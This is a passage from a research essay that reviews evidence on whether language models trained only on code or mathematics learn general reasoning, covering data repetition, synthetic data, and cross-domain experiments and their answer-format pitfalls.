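For code, having the equivalent of 14.8 trillion fresh tokens instead of 36 trillion has a fairly small effect on loss, because loss falls slowly as data grow. In Luo's fit for code, the exponent β is about 0.3, so going from 1 trillion fresh tokens to 36 trillion would shrink the data term of the loss by about 66%, and going to 14.8 trillion would shrink it by about 55%. If both formulas held at this scale, repetition would give roughly five-sixths of the improvement that fresh code would.

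That condition may well not hold. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted *R*\* to 182 runs on English web text, using models with up to 9 billion weights and up to 500 passes. Their longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, a fortieth of the total in the example. They excluded runs in which extra passes or weights had visibly made the model worse, because their formula cannot represent that. For some models trained for 44 passes, not many more than 36, the loss rose partway through training and finished well above the formula's prediction.

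Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly and got a lower estimate. They trained models on repeated web text and others of the same size on fresh text, then calculated how many fresh tokens would have produced the same loss as the repeated text. A second pass was worth nearly as much as new data. But the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes when the model had few training tokens per weight, and after about ten when it had 300 per weight. Under the 2023 formula, that drop takes about 25 passes. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same data, repetition led to a higher loss.

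In these experiments, the harm from repetition depended on the ratio of distinct tokens to weights. With 1 billion distinct tokens, a model with 127 million weights did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion weights did best after about four. A model with 59 million weights, or about 17 distinct tokens per weight, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 passes. A model with 59 billion weights and a trillion distinct tokens of code would have the same ratio. If only the ratio matters, 36 passes might not harm such a model, though the later passes would add little. A model with a trillion weights trained on the same data would have one distinct token per weight, and the experiments suggest it would do best after four or five passes.

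Those figures are for ordinary web text, and code tolerates repetition less well. When Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven kinds of text, the loss on GitHub code after 16 passes was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Repetition did more harm when the text was more predictable. Code's repetitiveness, which makes a model need more code, therefore also seems to reduce the number of useful passes over the same code.

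Better training methods could raise these limits. Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, two standard ways of discouraging a network from memorizing, and they cite evidence that weight decay reduces the harm from repetition. They also tried splitting the text into different tokens on each pass. This cut the rise in loss between four and 16 passes from 0.218 bits per byte in an ordinary model to 0.054, but it made results slightly worse when there were only a few passes. Another option is a diffusion model, which learns by restoring corrupted or hidden text instead of predicting one token after another. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two designs using Muennighoff's formula and finds that diffusion works better when data are limited.

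A developer could also look for more variety within the domain. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code* (a different paper from Luo's, despite the title), compared training twice on 64 billion tokens of one programming language with training once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of a second language. Six of the seven languages did better with a partner, usually by a few percent, while Python mostly did slightly worse. Java's loss fell by about 20% when C# replaced the second pass. That figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that a second pass is almost as good as fresh data, since it would mean that C# taught the model more about Java than new Java code would have. Public code corpora already contain dozens of languages, so their trillion tokens include most of this benefit.

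### Generating more data

Since repeating the same data eventually stops helping, most plans for training on code or mathematics rely on synthetic data, which a computer can check. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had language models turn web documents into short lessons that combined text, mathematical expressions and code. They kept only the lessons whose code ran and produced the expected output. This gave them 50 billion tokens, the largest synthetic part of MegaMath.

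Checking guarantees that the data are correct, but a model can still run out of things to learn from them. A few lines of code can generate multiplication problems with ten-digit numbers, and there are 81 billion billion pairs to choose from, so a training run would never need to repeat one. But once a model has learned long multiplication, it predicts each new answer almost perfectly, so further examples barely change its weights.

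Self-play like AlphaZero's should avoid this, because the tasks get harder as the system improves. But a program that plays go against itself automatically gets a suitable opponent, whereas a mathematical system needs a way to choose problems that are within reach and different from those it has already solved.

When nobody controls that choice, adding more data can stop helping, as Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Prismatic Synthesis*. They asked a large language model to write mathematics problems, giving it five existing ones as examples each time, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the results. The smaller model's average score on seven benchmarks stopped improving at around 50,000 to 100,000 problems. They also tried a popular remedy, asking for each problem in the voice of a different imaginary person. This raised the score when there were fewer than 5,000 problems, but with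 more problems the score leveled off at the same value as before.

The personas failed because they changed each problem's story but not its mathematics. In a separate test, the team generated one set of problems from 10,000 starting examples and 100 personas, and another from 100 starting examples and 10,000 personas. They trained a model on 50,000 problems from each set and tested both on unfamiliar benchmarks. The model trained on the set with more starting examples achieved 63% of the score of a model trained on the full pool of 1.5 million problems, while the model trained on the set with more personas achieved 42%.

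One method selects training problems by the effect they would have on a model. It uses a small model to calculate each problem's gradient, the direction in which training on that problem would push the weights. It then groups problems with similar gradients and uses a language model to generate new ones, keeping only those that fall into groups with few problems. After many rounds, it had produced a million problems with solutions, and scores were still improving. A model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on this set, beat DeepSeek's comparable model on six of seven benchmarks, although the solutions came from a much smaller teacher model than DeepSeek had used.

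So the early plateau came from the generating method, and a better method moved it at least tenfold. It may not be possible to move it as far as pretraining requires. Even at 10,000 tokens each, a million solutions would total 10 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of a 36-trillion-token run. The models that learned from these problems had already been through general pretraining, so they may have had less left to learn from each problem than a model starting from scratch.

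Synthetic data from a general language model also brings in knowledge from outside the domain. Jung's team and Zhou's team both used such models to generate their data. A general model can write a problem about interest rates or a leaking bath because its training data covered banks and plumbing, and some of that knowledge passes into the problem. A trillion tokens of this material might be useful, but a model trained on it would have learned indirectly from the generator's general training data. To keep strictly to one domain, the developer would need a generator limited to that domain, such as a program that searches for proofs or a model trained only on code. Neither *MegaMath* nor *Prismatic Synthesis* tests how soon such a generator's output would become repetitive.

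### What enough data would show about other domains

If a developer had 36 trillion fresh tokens of strict code, the scaling laws would give a reasonable guess at how well a model trained on them would predict more code, but not at how well it would do anything else. Luo and colleagues measured loss only on a private collection of production software, and a model's loss in one domain doesn't determine its behavior elsewhere, as discussed in the argument for a ceiling.

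Tokens from different domains are also poor substitutes for one another beyond a certain share. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of an 84-billion-token English corpus with Python and tested the resulting models on 19 language tasks. Average scores held up until code made up half of the training data, then dropped quickly. Scores on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, jumped as soon as the team added any code. Luo and colleagues did the reverse, adding prose to code. The prose improved code prediction in small models trained on little code, but worsened it in larger models. A developer who cared only about predicting code would therefore have a reason to leave prose out, even if the model needed it to reason about other things.

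The shortage also makes a real experiment harder to interpret. If a model made 36 passes over a trillion tokens of code and then failed every test of general reasoning, people who believe in a ceiling would blame the narrowness of the data. But the cause could also be the repetition, which gives the model many chances to memorize the programs, so one domain might still be enough. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a second model of the same size for 36 passes over a trillion tokens of mixed text. If that model could reason, repetition alone would not explain the code model's failure.

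## What models trained on code alone can do

Researchers have trained several models from scratch on code alone, most of them very small. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison, training six models that differed only in the share of code in their data: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Each model had 470 million weights and trained on 200 billion tokens. The code came from public GitHub repositories and covered 25 programming languages. The rest of the data was web pages, books, papers and Wikipedia. The team removed GitHub and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, from this text to minimize the code in it.

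### Answering questions in English

The team then asked the models questions in English, with no further training. A "reasoning" score averaged 11 benchmarks, including choosing the right ending for a story and working out what a pronoun refers to. A "world knowledge" score came from two sets of factual questions.

The model trained on 25% code scored highest on reasoning, 3.4% above the text-only model. Scores held up until code made up 75% of the data, then fell quickly. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the text-only model on reasoning and 86% below it on world knowledge. The drop in world knowledge is unsurprising, since programs contain few of the facts that such tests cover.

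The first drop is harder to interpret because a model can get many of these questions right by guessing. Most of the 11 benchmarks offer two to four options, so random answers would score about 35 to 40%. In a related set of runs, Aryabumi and colleagues report absolute scores of 44.7% for a code-only model and 49.0% for a text-only one. The code-only model therefore beat guessing by only 5 to 10 points, and the text-only model by 9 to 14.

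The gap in those runs was also about half as large as in the six-model comparison, even though the text-only model trained on twice as many tokens. One reason may be that a fifth of the code model's data was in markup formats. About half of those files were Markdown, which programmers mostly use for documentation, so the model trained on a fair amount of English. The markup can't be the whole reason, because in a separate test the same share of it raised a code-only model's reasoning score by only 2.8%.

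Models this small do poorly on such questions whatever they train on. By the rule of thumb for estimating training compute, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model used about 17,000 times as much compute as each of these six. The experiment shows that a small code-only model does worse on English questions than a small text-only one, but it doesn't show whether the gap would close or widen with scale.

### Learning from text after code

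The same team got a very different result by training a model on code first and text afterwards. The model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, including the markup, and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text and 10% code. It scored 53.3% on reasoning, a relative gain of 8.8% over the 49.0% scored by a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The two models tied on world knowledge.

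This result is relevant to quick adaptation because it measures how well code prepared the model to learn from text. The code-first model overtook the text-only model on reasoning after reading less than half as much text, so the initial code improved reasoning more than the text-only model's extra 220 billion tokens of text did.

The code-first model's result supports the unlocking view less than it may seem to. That view predicts that a modest amount of text would be enough, perhaps a hundredth of what a fresh network needs, but the code-first model was trained on 180 billion tokens, nearly half as many as the text-only model. The code that made up a tenth of the second stage may also have contributed, since a small share of code had helped in the six-model comparison. To isolate the effect of the first stage, the team would have needed to train a fresh network on the second stage alone.

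Nor did the model have to start with code alone. Another model, whose first stage was half code and half text, reached 53.0%.

The advantage also disappeared with a little more training. Developers often end pretraining with a "cooldown", a short stage on their best data. Aryabumi and colleagues used 40 billion tokens of high-quality text, mathematics, code and instructions for theirs. The text-only model's reasoning score rose to 54.1%, while the code-first model's fell to 52.1%. The text-only model had seen almost no code before the cooldown, which may be why it gained so much. If so, the 8 billion tokens of code in the cooldown helped it as much as 200 billion at the start helped the code-first model.

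Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, examined which skills code makes easier to learn. Their models had 374 million weights, and they trained five copies of each from different random starting points to measure chance variation. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the text with code. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. The second design matters because a model that does worse in the first might have been trained on too little English.

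They then fine-tuned the models to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A girl ate the cake on the table", for example, becomes something like `eat(agent = girl, theme = cake(on = table))`. During fine-tuning, phrases such as "on the table" described only the object of a sentence. In the hardest part of the test, such phrases described the subject, so the model had to combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. With the simpler of two notations, accuracy on these sentences rose by about 1.5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of code when total data was fixed, and by about 1.7 when the amount of text was fixed. Models with added code also did better than models given the same amount of extra text. With the more complicated notation, accuracy stayed close to zero for all the models.

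Petty and colleagues found that code had made the models better at working out who did what to whom. It made almost no difference to whether the models balanced their brackets, so learning to close brackets explains little of the improvement.

The improvement did not extend to a similar task with English output. More code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, even when the amount of text stayed the same. It also hurt performance on questions about implied meanings, shared word roots and general knowledge. More code helped with multi-digit arithmetic, although when the total amount of data was fixed, the benefit peaked with code at 40 to 50% of the data. Across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, code did not significantly change average performance, but it made results more uneven across tasks and raised performance on the tasks that benefited most.

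Code helped most on tasks whose answers looked like code or arithmetic, which is consistent with a ceiling that is higher for some skills than for others. But none of these models was trained on code alone, and Petty and colleagues warn that a model trained on almost no text would have difficulty interpreting the prompts.

### Logic puzzles in the prompt

In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* (2024), Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues trained models on code alone, one for each of ten programming languages. They compared these with models trained on Wikipedia or on one of two collections of web pages. Most of the models had 124 million weights and were trained with three passes over about 200 million tokens, whereas each of Aryabumi's six models was trained on 200 billion.

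The main test was a set of logic puzzles called FLD. In each puzzle, the model gets deliberately meaningless facts, for example that one odd event prevents another, and must decide whether they prove a statement, disprove it or leave it unknown. Common sense doesn't help, so the puzzles separate reasoning from knowledge unusually well. The prompt included three solved examples.

Nine of the ten code models got between 29% and 35% right, while the Java model got 5%. The Wikipedia model got 14%, and the two web-page models got none right. Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that programming languages contain something that brings out logical inference.

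The scores don't support that conclusion. With three possible answers, random guessing would get about a third right, and the best code models did no better. They had learned to give one of the three permitted answers, whereas the web-page model gave a wrong or nonexistent answer and then repeated part of the prompt over and over. Training on code seems to have taught the models a simple kind of rule induction, noticing from three examples that every answer is one of three words, but this falls well short of deduction.

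A second test, bAbI, consists of short stories followed by questions with one-word answers. The code models got 3 to 7% right and the text models at most 1%. When the team trained larger models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, those trained on Python and those trained on web text scored almost the same on these stories.

The team also rewrote the logic puzzles in symbols, so that a hypothesis might read "B implies not C". This removed much of the English that could have confused a code model, though the instructions stayed in English. The Python model still scored 33%. On the unlocking view, a model that could already do the logic should have improved once the vocabulary was simpler. But this model had so little training data that it may never have learned the logic.

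Fine-tuning on 10,000 puzzles with written proofs reversed the ranking, with the model pretrained on web text solving 50% of new puzzles and the Python model 34%. On puzzles that took a single step of deduction, the scores were 77% and 53%. Aryabumi and colleagues found a benefit from starting with code, but their model had 180 billion tokens of text from which to learn English. Uchiyama's Python model had to learn both the logic and the language from 10,000 examples, while the web-text model already knew the language.

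*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) provides better evidence on rule induction, from a larger model. It tests models on artificial languages with randomly generated rules, which they must work out from the prompt. StarCoder2-15B, trained mostly on code and text about code, scored 73.5% and 87.7% on the two measures. The general model Falcon-7B scored 69.0% and 84.9%, and Qwen2.5-32B, a newer general model with about twice as many weights as StarCoder2, scored 76.8% and 88.3%. Training mostly on code was therefore not a large disadvantage on this test. The test may not be very sensitive, though, since Qwen2.5-32B scored only about 8 and 3 points higher than Falcon-7B despite having more than four times as many weights.

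### Larger code models

ByteDance's Seed-Coder, which has 8.2 billion weights and was trained on 6 trillion tokens, is the nearest thing to a code-only model at a larger scale. According to *Seed-Coder*, the first trillion tokens came from web pages about code and mathematics, the next 4 trillion were curated code, and the last trillion were used in a further stage of pretraining. The model started with more than five times as much web text as Aryabumi's code-first model was trained on in its second stage. Its developers still describe its general language ability as limited.

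Independent scores agree with them. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025), a report on a rival code model, gives results for Seed-Coder's base version on three tests in ordinary language:

| Model | Weights | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder | 8.2 billion | 36.0% | 10.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 83.9% | 46.6% | – |
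| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 billion | 34.5% | 15.4% | – |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and Seed-Coder did barely better. A general model of similar size might also lack the necessary science, though. GSM8K is more informative because its problems take several steps of arithmetic and require a numerical answer, which a model can almost never guess. Seed-Coder's score of 36% means that a model trained mostly on code can solve many unfamiliar word problems in English. But its training data also included a great deal of mathematical prose, so the score is weak evidence of what a model can learn from code alone.

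The other two rows come from the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), whose models were general models before they specialized in code. On these two tests, Seed-Coder performed about as well as a Qwen model one-sixteenth its size. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different test settings, and Qwen's developers may have trained on more problems like these. But the gap is large enough that broader training probably explains much of it.

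A newer model, *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026), uses Seed-Coder's design and data but is trained by diffusion, which made it better at coding. Its developers expect its mathematical and general abilities to be limited because it was not trained on much data from other areas.

Others have chosen broader data. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, trained its latest code model on about 10.6 trillion tokens of general web text, code and mathematics, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Even the code included programs with added summaries and task descriptions in English. Developers who want a good programming model evidently consider prose useful, so they are unlikely to run the strict experiment by accident.

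### Programs and the prose around them

The larger code models all learned from corpora that contained prose as well as programs, so their abilities outside programming could have come from either. Uchiyama and colleagues tested this on a small scale by removing the comments from their Python data. The score on the logic puzzles fell from 34% to 23%. When they also replaced every name in the code with a random string, such as `wPSRoTdu` for `img`, the score fell to zero.

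This was about as strict as a code corpus can be. A score of zero is far below chance, so the model must have failed to produce the permitted answers at all. It had seen hardly any English words, but the test required it to read English and answer "PROVED" or "DISPROVED". Scrambling the names, so that the programs no longer made sense, also reduced the score to zero. The team takes this as a sign that models learn something from how the parts of a program depend on one another. That may be true, but even training on intact code produced only chance-level answers, so the experiment can't show that what they learned was logic.

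Aryabumi and colleagues added prose to code-only training data. When they replaced 15% of the code with bug discussions, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks, the reasoning score rose by 6.3%. Replacing 10% with synthetic Python problems with formally verified solutions raised it by 9%. Programming problems usually include a description of the task, so English may have contributed to this gain too, although better code could also explain it.

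Zhao and colleagues trained two models at a much larger scale, one with strict code and one without. Both learned from the mixtures of code and prose in their 10-trillion-token corpus. The model with strict code was much better at programming, but its average mathematics score was 14.38% lower than the other model's. The difference was negligible on easy school problems, but its score was 23% lower on MATH and 47% lower on OlympiadBench.

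Strict code also slightly lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense, by 2.1% on PIQA and 2.4% on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that models with a billion weights tended to score much lower on both tests when code made up a larger share of their training data, but tended to score higher on questions about social situations. The paper suggests that code lacks descriptions of the physical world, and warns that small-scale results about data mixtures may not hold for larger models.

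The 14% figure is less reliable than it looks. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other model designs, and strict code lowered the mathematics average in all four, by 3 to 6% in three of them and by 20% in the smallest. But all four did better with strict code on OlympiadBench, where the main experiment had found one of the largest drops. The general finding that strict code did not improve mathematics is therefore well supported, but the results for individual tests are not.

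The models were also probably trained on only a small part of the corpus. The paper reports 24,000 training steps of 2,048 passages each, or about 49 million passages in total. If the passages were 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, as is common, each model was trained on between 200 and 400 billion tokens. That is similar to the amount used in the experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues and about a hundredth of the amount used in a frontier run.

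Zhao and colleagues argue that the reasoning gains other researchers had credited to code came from mixtures of code, mathematics and explanation. They did not test this by removing the mixtures, which remained in the training data for both models. Their more direct evidence comes from mathematical text. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the layout of code and used it to find mathematical writing with a similar structure, such as solutions divided into explicit steps and checks. Replacing part of the ordinary mathematics with this material raised the average mathematics score by 17.56%, though scores on easy problems fell a little. The selected texts were about five times as long as typical problems from the MATH dataset and contained more steps of derivation, so the gain may have come from longer worked solutions, whether or not they resembled code.

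Their explanation helps reconcile the two large experiments. Aryabumi and colleagues removed GitHub and Stack Exchange from their text, so the model with no code was also trained on very little text that mixed code with explanation. Adding code files, including their comments, gave the other models some of both. Zhao's models already had plenty of mixed material, so adding strict code improved little except their programming skill.

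But Zhao and colleagues measured the marginal value of code in a broad mixture. A negative result means that, for mathematics, the other data were a better use of the same training budget. It does not mean that code teaches no reasoning, because the model without code could learn the same skills from mathematics and prose. A small share of code can even have the opposite effect from code alone. In Aryabumi's six models, training on a quarter code raised the reasoning score, while training only on code lowered it. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model only on strict code, which would have to learn any reasoning from the programs themselves.

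## Models trained from scratch only on mathematics or only on programming problems

A model trained from random weights on only one subject cannot draw on training in any other. Hassid and colleagues trained some models this way on competition mathematics and others on competitive programming. The models clearly learned to solve new problems in their own subject. Their scores of zero in the other subject, mentioned earlier, are harder to interpret.

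### How the models were trained

The team used the design of Qwen2.5, a family of general models from Alibaba, in four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. For each size and subject, it trained one model from random weights and another from Qwen2.5's published weights, which Alibaba had pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens of problems with worked solutions. These runs were small by current standards. Training each of the largest models from scratch took roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

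The mathematics data came from *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025). They consist of 540,000 problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, and 3.2 million solutions written by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The programming data came from *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). They consist of 34,125 problems from ten programming websites and about 2.6 million solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in Python and C++. There are about 75 solutions per programming problem and six per mathematics problem.

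Both datasets extend beyond a single domain because their solutions include the long English reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce before answering. The "code-only" models were therefore trained on billions of tokens of English about small numbers, mistakes and special cases. On a test problem that asked for a program to move the bottom cards of a stack to the top, a code model trained from scratch worked through a stack of five cards in English, wrote the program, and checked it against two examples.

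The solutions also came from models trained on broad data. A network might learn to reason by imitating them, but this doesn't show that it could have learned the same methods from ordinary programs or formal proofs.

### Results within the subject

The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over ten attempts per problem. MATH-500 is a set of 500 high-school math problems, and LiveCodeBench V5 has 327 problems from programming contests. The "10B" columns are for models that were first trained on 10 billion tokens of general text.

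| Weights | MATH-500, from scratch | MATH-500, 10B | MATH-500, full pretraining | LiveCodeBench, from scratch | LiveCodeBench, 10B | LiveCodeBench, full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.4 | 70.4 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 49.2 |
| 3 billion | 74.8 | 81.2 | 92.9 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 55.6 |
| 7 billion | 79.5 | 88.0 | 93.6 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| 14 billion | 79.2 | 88.0 | 92.5 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

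The largest model trained only on mathematics solved 79.2% of MATH-500, and the largest trained only on programming problems solved 51.0% of LiveCodeBench. Full pretraining raised these scores by 13 and 9 points, respectively.

The 14-billion-weight mathematics model solved a problem from a 2025 American competition, which was to find the sum of all number bases *b* greater than 9 in which "17" divides "97". In base *b* these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. The model rewrote 9*b* + 7 as 9(*b* + 7) − 56 and concluded that *b* + 7 must divide 56. Since *b* + 7 must be more than 16, it can only be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70. The model then checked both bases by division.

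The from-scratch model could have seen a similar problem in training, because people discuss these competitions on the forums that supplied the data. Moshkov's team removed questions that closely resembled those in popular benchmarks, but such filters can miss some. The best check is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament of November 2025, held months after the team published the dataset. The from-scratch model solved 25.3% of its 30 problems, and the fully pretrained model solved 40.3%. The from-scratch model can't have memorized solutions to problems that didn't yet exist, so narrow training did produce several-step reasoning on new problems.

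Scale helped more in programming than in mathematics. Going from 1.5 to 14 billion weights raised the from-scratch score on LiveCodeBench by 16 points, but raised the score on MATH-500 by only 5, with no gain beyond 7 billion weights. In mathematics, the smallest pretrained model comfortably beat the largest from-scratch one. The amount of data stayed fixed as the models grew, so the leveling-off may not reflect a ceiling within the subject. Moshkov's team capped each solution at 16,384 tokens, so the 3.2 million solutions hold at most about 52 billion tokens, and training must have gone through the set about twice or more.

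### What a score of zero means

Hassid and colleagues then tested each model on the other subject. Every model trained from scratch scored 0.0%, and the best score among the fully pretrained models was 0.4%. The team concludes that training on one kind of problem alone is not enough for reasoning to generalize.

Results from the pretrained models make that conclusion less secure. Before it was trained on programming, the general model with 7 billion weights solved 61.8% of MATH-500 when marking accepted an answer anywhere in the output. Afterward, it scored 0.1%. The training might have erased its mathematical skill, or the model might have kept the skill but no longer used it when asked, or it might have written correct answers in a form that earned no credit.

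Scores on these tests depend heavily on answer format. Under strict marking, a mathematics answer counts only inside a "boxed" command, and a program counts only inside a marked block of Python. The same 7-billion-weight general model scored 4.2% under strict marking, 58 points lower than under relaxed marking. Hassid and colleagues report relaxed scores only for the general models before the extra training, so it is unclear how much of the later collapse was due to format.

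The code models' scores of 0.0% are also suspiciously low. With ten attempts at each of 500 problems, a score that rounds to 0.0% means at most two of 5,000 answers were correct. Many answers to school mathematics problems are small whole numbers, so a program that always put "2" in the box would almost certainly do better. A model that tried to solve the problems but reasoned badly should get a few right by luck. The code models had probably stopped giving boxed answers and were writing programs instead, as they had throughout their training.

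Another experiment shows how strong such habits can be. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a general model on logic puzzles using one fixed prompt layout. The model later solved 73.2% of MATH-500 with that layout, but 1.8% with the layout that Qwen models normally use. The weights and problems were the same, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain the difference.

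Ahmad and colleagues found a similar gap between two programming languages. An earlier 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on Python solutions, solved 51.3% of a set of contest problems in Python but only 4.3% of the same problems in C++, although planning a solution takes much the same reasoning in either language. A newer model trained on solutions in both languages solved 55.2% in Python and 51.9% in C++.

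Longer training seems to make these habits harder to break. Moshkov and colleagues could not get DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B to write solutions that mixed reasoning with runnable Python, using either instructions or examples. They suspect that extensive training on reasoning tasks had fixed the models' solution format. When asked, a general model lightly trained on reasoning included Python in about half of its solutions. Training on 100 billion tokens in a single format is very heavy by that standard.

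Narrow training can also weaken a skill without removing it. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 14 billion weights on a small set of mathematics solutions. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, a decline that could by itself lower results on any test that requires a particular answer format. When the team instead trained the same starting model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, its LiveCodeBench score rose to 40.6%.

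*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) finds that during supervised fine-tuning, models' reasoning on unfamiliar kinds of problems first improves and then declines. Reinforcement learning afterwards mainly restores the lost ability, and only if the fine-tuning has not gone too far. The restored ability was probably still present in some form.

None of this proves that the from-scratch models had hidden abilities in the other subject, and they had no earlier training to lose. A model trained only on written mathematics had little chance to learn Python, so its zero on programming is almost no evidence about its reasoning. The code models had read plenty of English and arithmetic, which covered much of what the easier mathematics problems required. Their zero on mathematics would be good evidence for a ceiling if the marking had been fair.

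Researchers could find this out fairly easily. They could mark the answers less strictly, ask the code model to write a program that prints the solution to each mathematics problem, or test whether it adapts quickly to mathematics. Hassid and colleagues report none of these tests.

### Ten billion tokens of general text

Training first on 10 billion tokens of general text closed between 25% and 84% of the gap to full pretraining in most configurations. The 14-billion-weight mathematics model benefited most, with its average on four competitions rising from 29.0% to 42.2%. Full pretraining reached 44.8%, so the rest of the 18 trillion tokens added less than 3 points.

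Smaller models gained less or did worse. At 1.5 billion weights, the general text lowered every score by 3 to 6 points. At 3 billion, it raised mathematics scores and barely changed programming scores. The cause is unclear, but the pattern suggests that a little general text doesn't always help.

For the larger models, the result fits part of the unlocking view. A small amount of outside text made narrow training much more effective. Anyone could supply that much text cheaply, which matters for plans to keep AI narrow. But these gains were all in the subject the models were then trained on, and the team published no cross-subject results for this version.

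### Code before mathematics

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues tested whether training on another subject prepares a model for mathematics better than training on general text. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 150 billion tokens of mathematical data, varying the training that came before. Every version started from the same generally pretrained model, including the "mathematics only" version, so the experiment did not compare models trained on a single subject, although people sometimes cite it that way.

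| Training after general pretraining | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Mathematics only | 20.5% | 13.1% |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% |
| More general text, then mathematics | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% |

The code and the extra general text each came to 400 billion tokens. Training on code first gave better results on both tests than training on the extra general text first, and Shao and colleagues conclude that training on code improves mathematical reasoning. But the benefit was small. On GSM8K, adding code raised the score by 1.4 points over mathematics alone, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of about 1,300 questions. The gain on MATH is more convincing because that test is larger.

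Training on a mix of mathematics and code gave worse results than training on mathematics alone when the model had to answer in prose. The team suspects the model was too small to learn both at once. The order of training therefore mattered as much as the presence of code, and the best order may be different for a larger model.

The experiment also shows that scores can depend heavily on the permitted form of an answer. After the code stage and before any of the added mathematics, the model solved 5.9% of the school problems in prose and 12.4% when it could write a Python program. Code had taught it something useful for mathematics, and a test in prose alone would have missed about half of it. The code models that scored zero on MATH-500 could not answer with programs.

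Forgetting was milder here than in the experiments by Hassid and colleagues. On HumanEval, a programming test that gives the start of a function and asks for the rest, the code stage raised the score from 12.2% to 25.0%. The mathematics stage brought it back down to 12.2%, so the model lost its gain from code but kept its earlier ability. Two things may have kept the score from falling to zero: the mathematical data came from varied web pages rather than millions of solutions in one format, and HumanEval shows the model what kind of output to produce.

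### Reinforcement learning on one subject

Several teams have trained models on a single subject by reinforcement learning and found gains in other subjects. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers to mathematics problems, and its score on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 64.6% to 68.6%. But the model had already been pretrained on general data and fine-tuned on mathematics, code and science. It could solve most of the programming problems before the reinforcement learning began, so the experiment can't show that mathematics alone would have taught it to program.

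When Li and colleagues started from a general model that had not been fine-tuned, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its average score on logic puzzles from 9.1% to 22.4% but lowered its average on programming from 67.5% to 64.2%. Most of the puzzle gain came from one set of grid puzzles, where the score rose from 0.3% to 18.4%. A sister model that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions scored 31.5% on that set with no further training. Training on mathematics may therefore have improved the first model's ability to give answers in the required form as much as its logic.

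Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and a network with random weights produces nothing to reward. For this reason, Hassid and colleagues used worked solutions and regard pretraining as necessary for reinforcement learning.

How much training in one subject helps in others also seems to depend on what pretraining covered. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained general models separately on each of six domains, using 3,000 problems per domain. Scores in mathematics, code and science often improved after training on a different domain. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what programs would do, and questions about tables improved mainly after training on the same kind of problem. The team suspects that the models had learned a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining,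 which reinforcement learning could then draw out. They could not test this directly because they had not controlled the pretraining data.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the training data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic word problems from networks of linked quantities and set the same kind of network in different stories, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They trained a model with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of these problems. One type of story appeared in problems of 2 to 20 steps, and the other only in two-step problems, if at all. They varied the share of this second type, then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half of them from each type.

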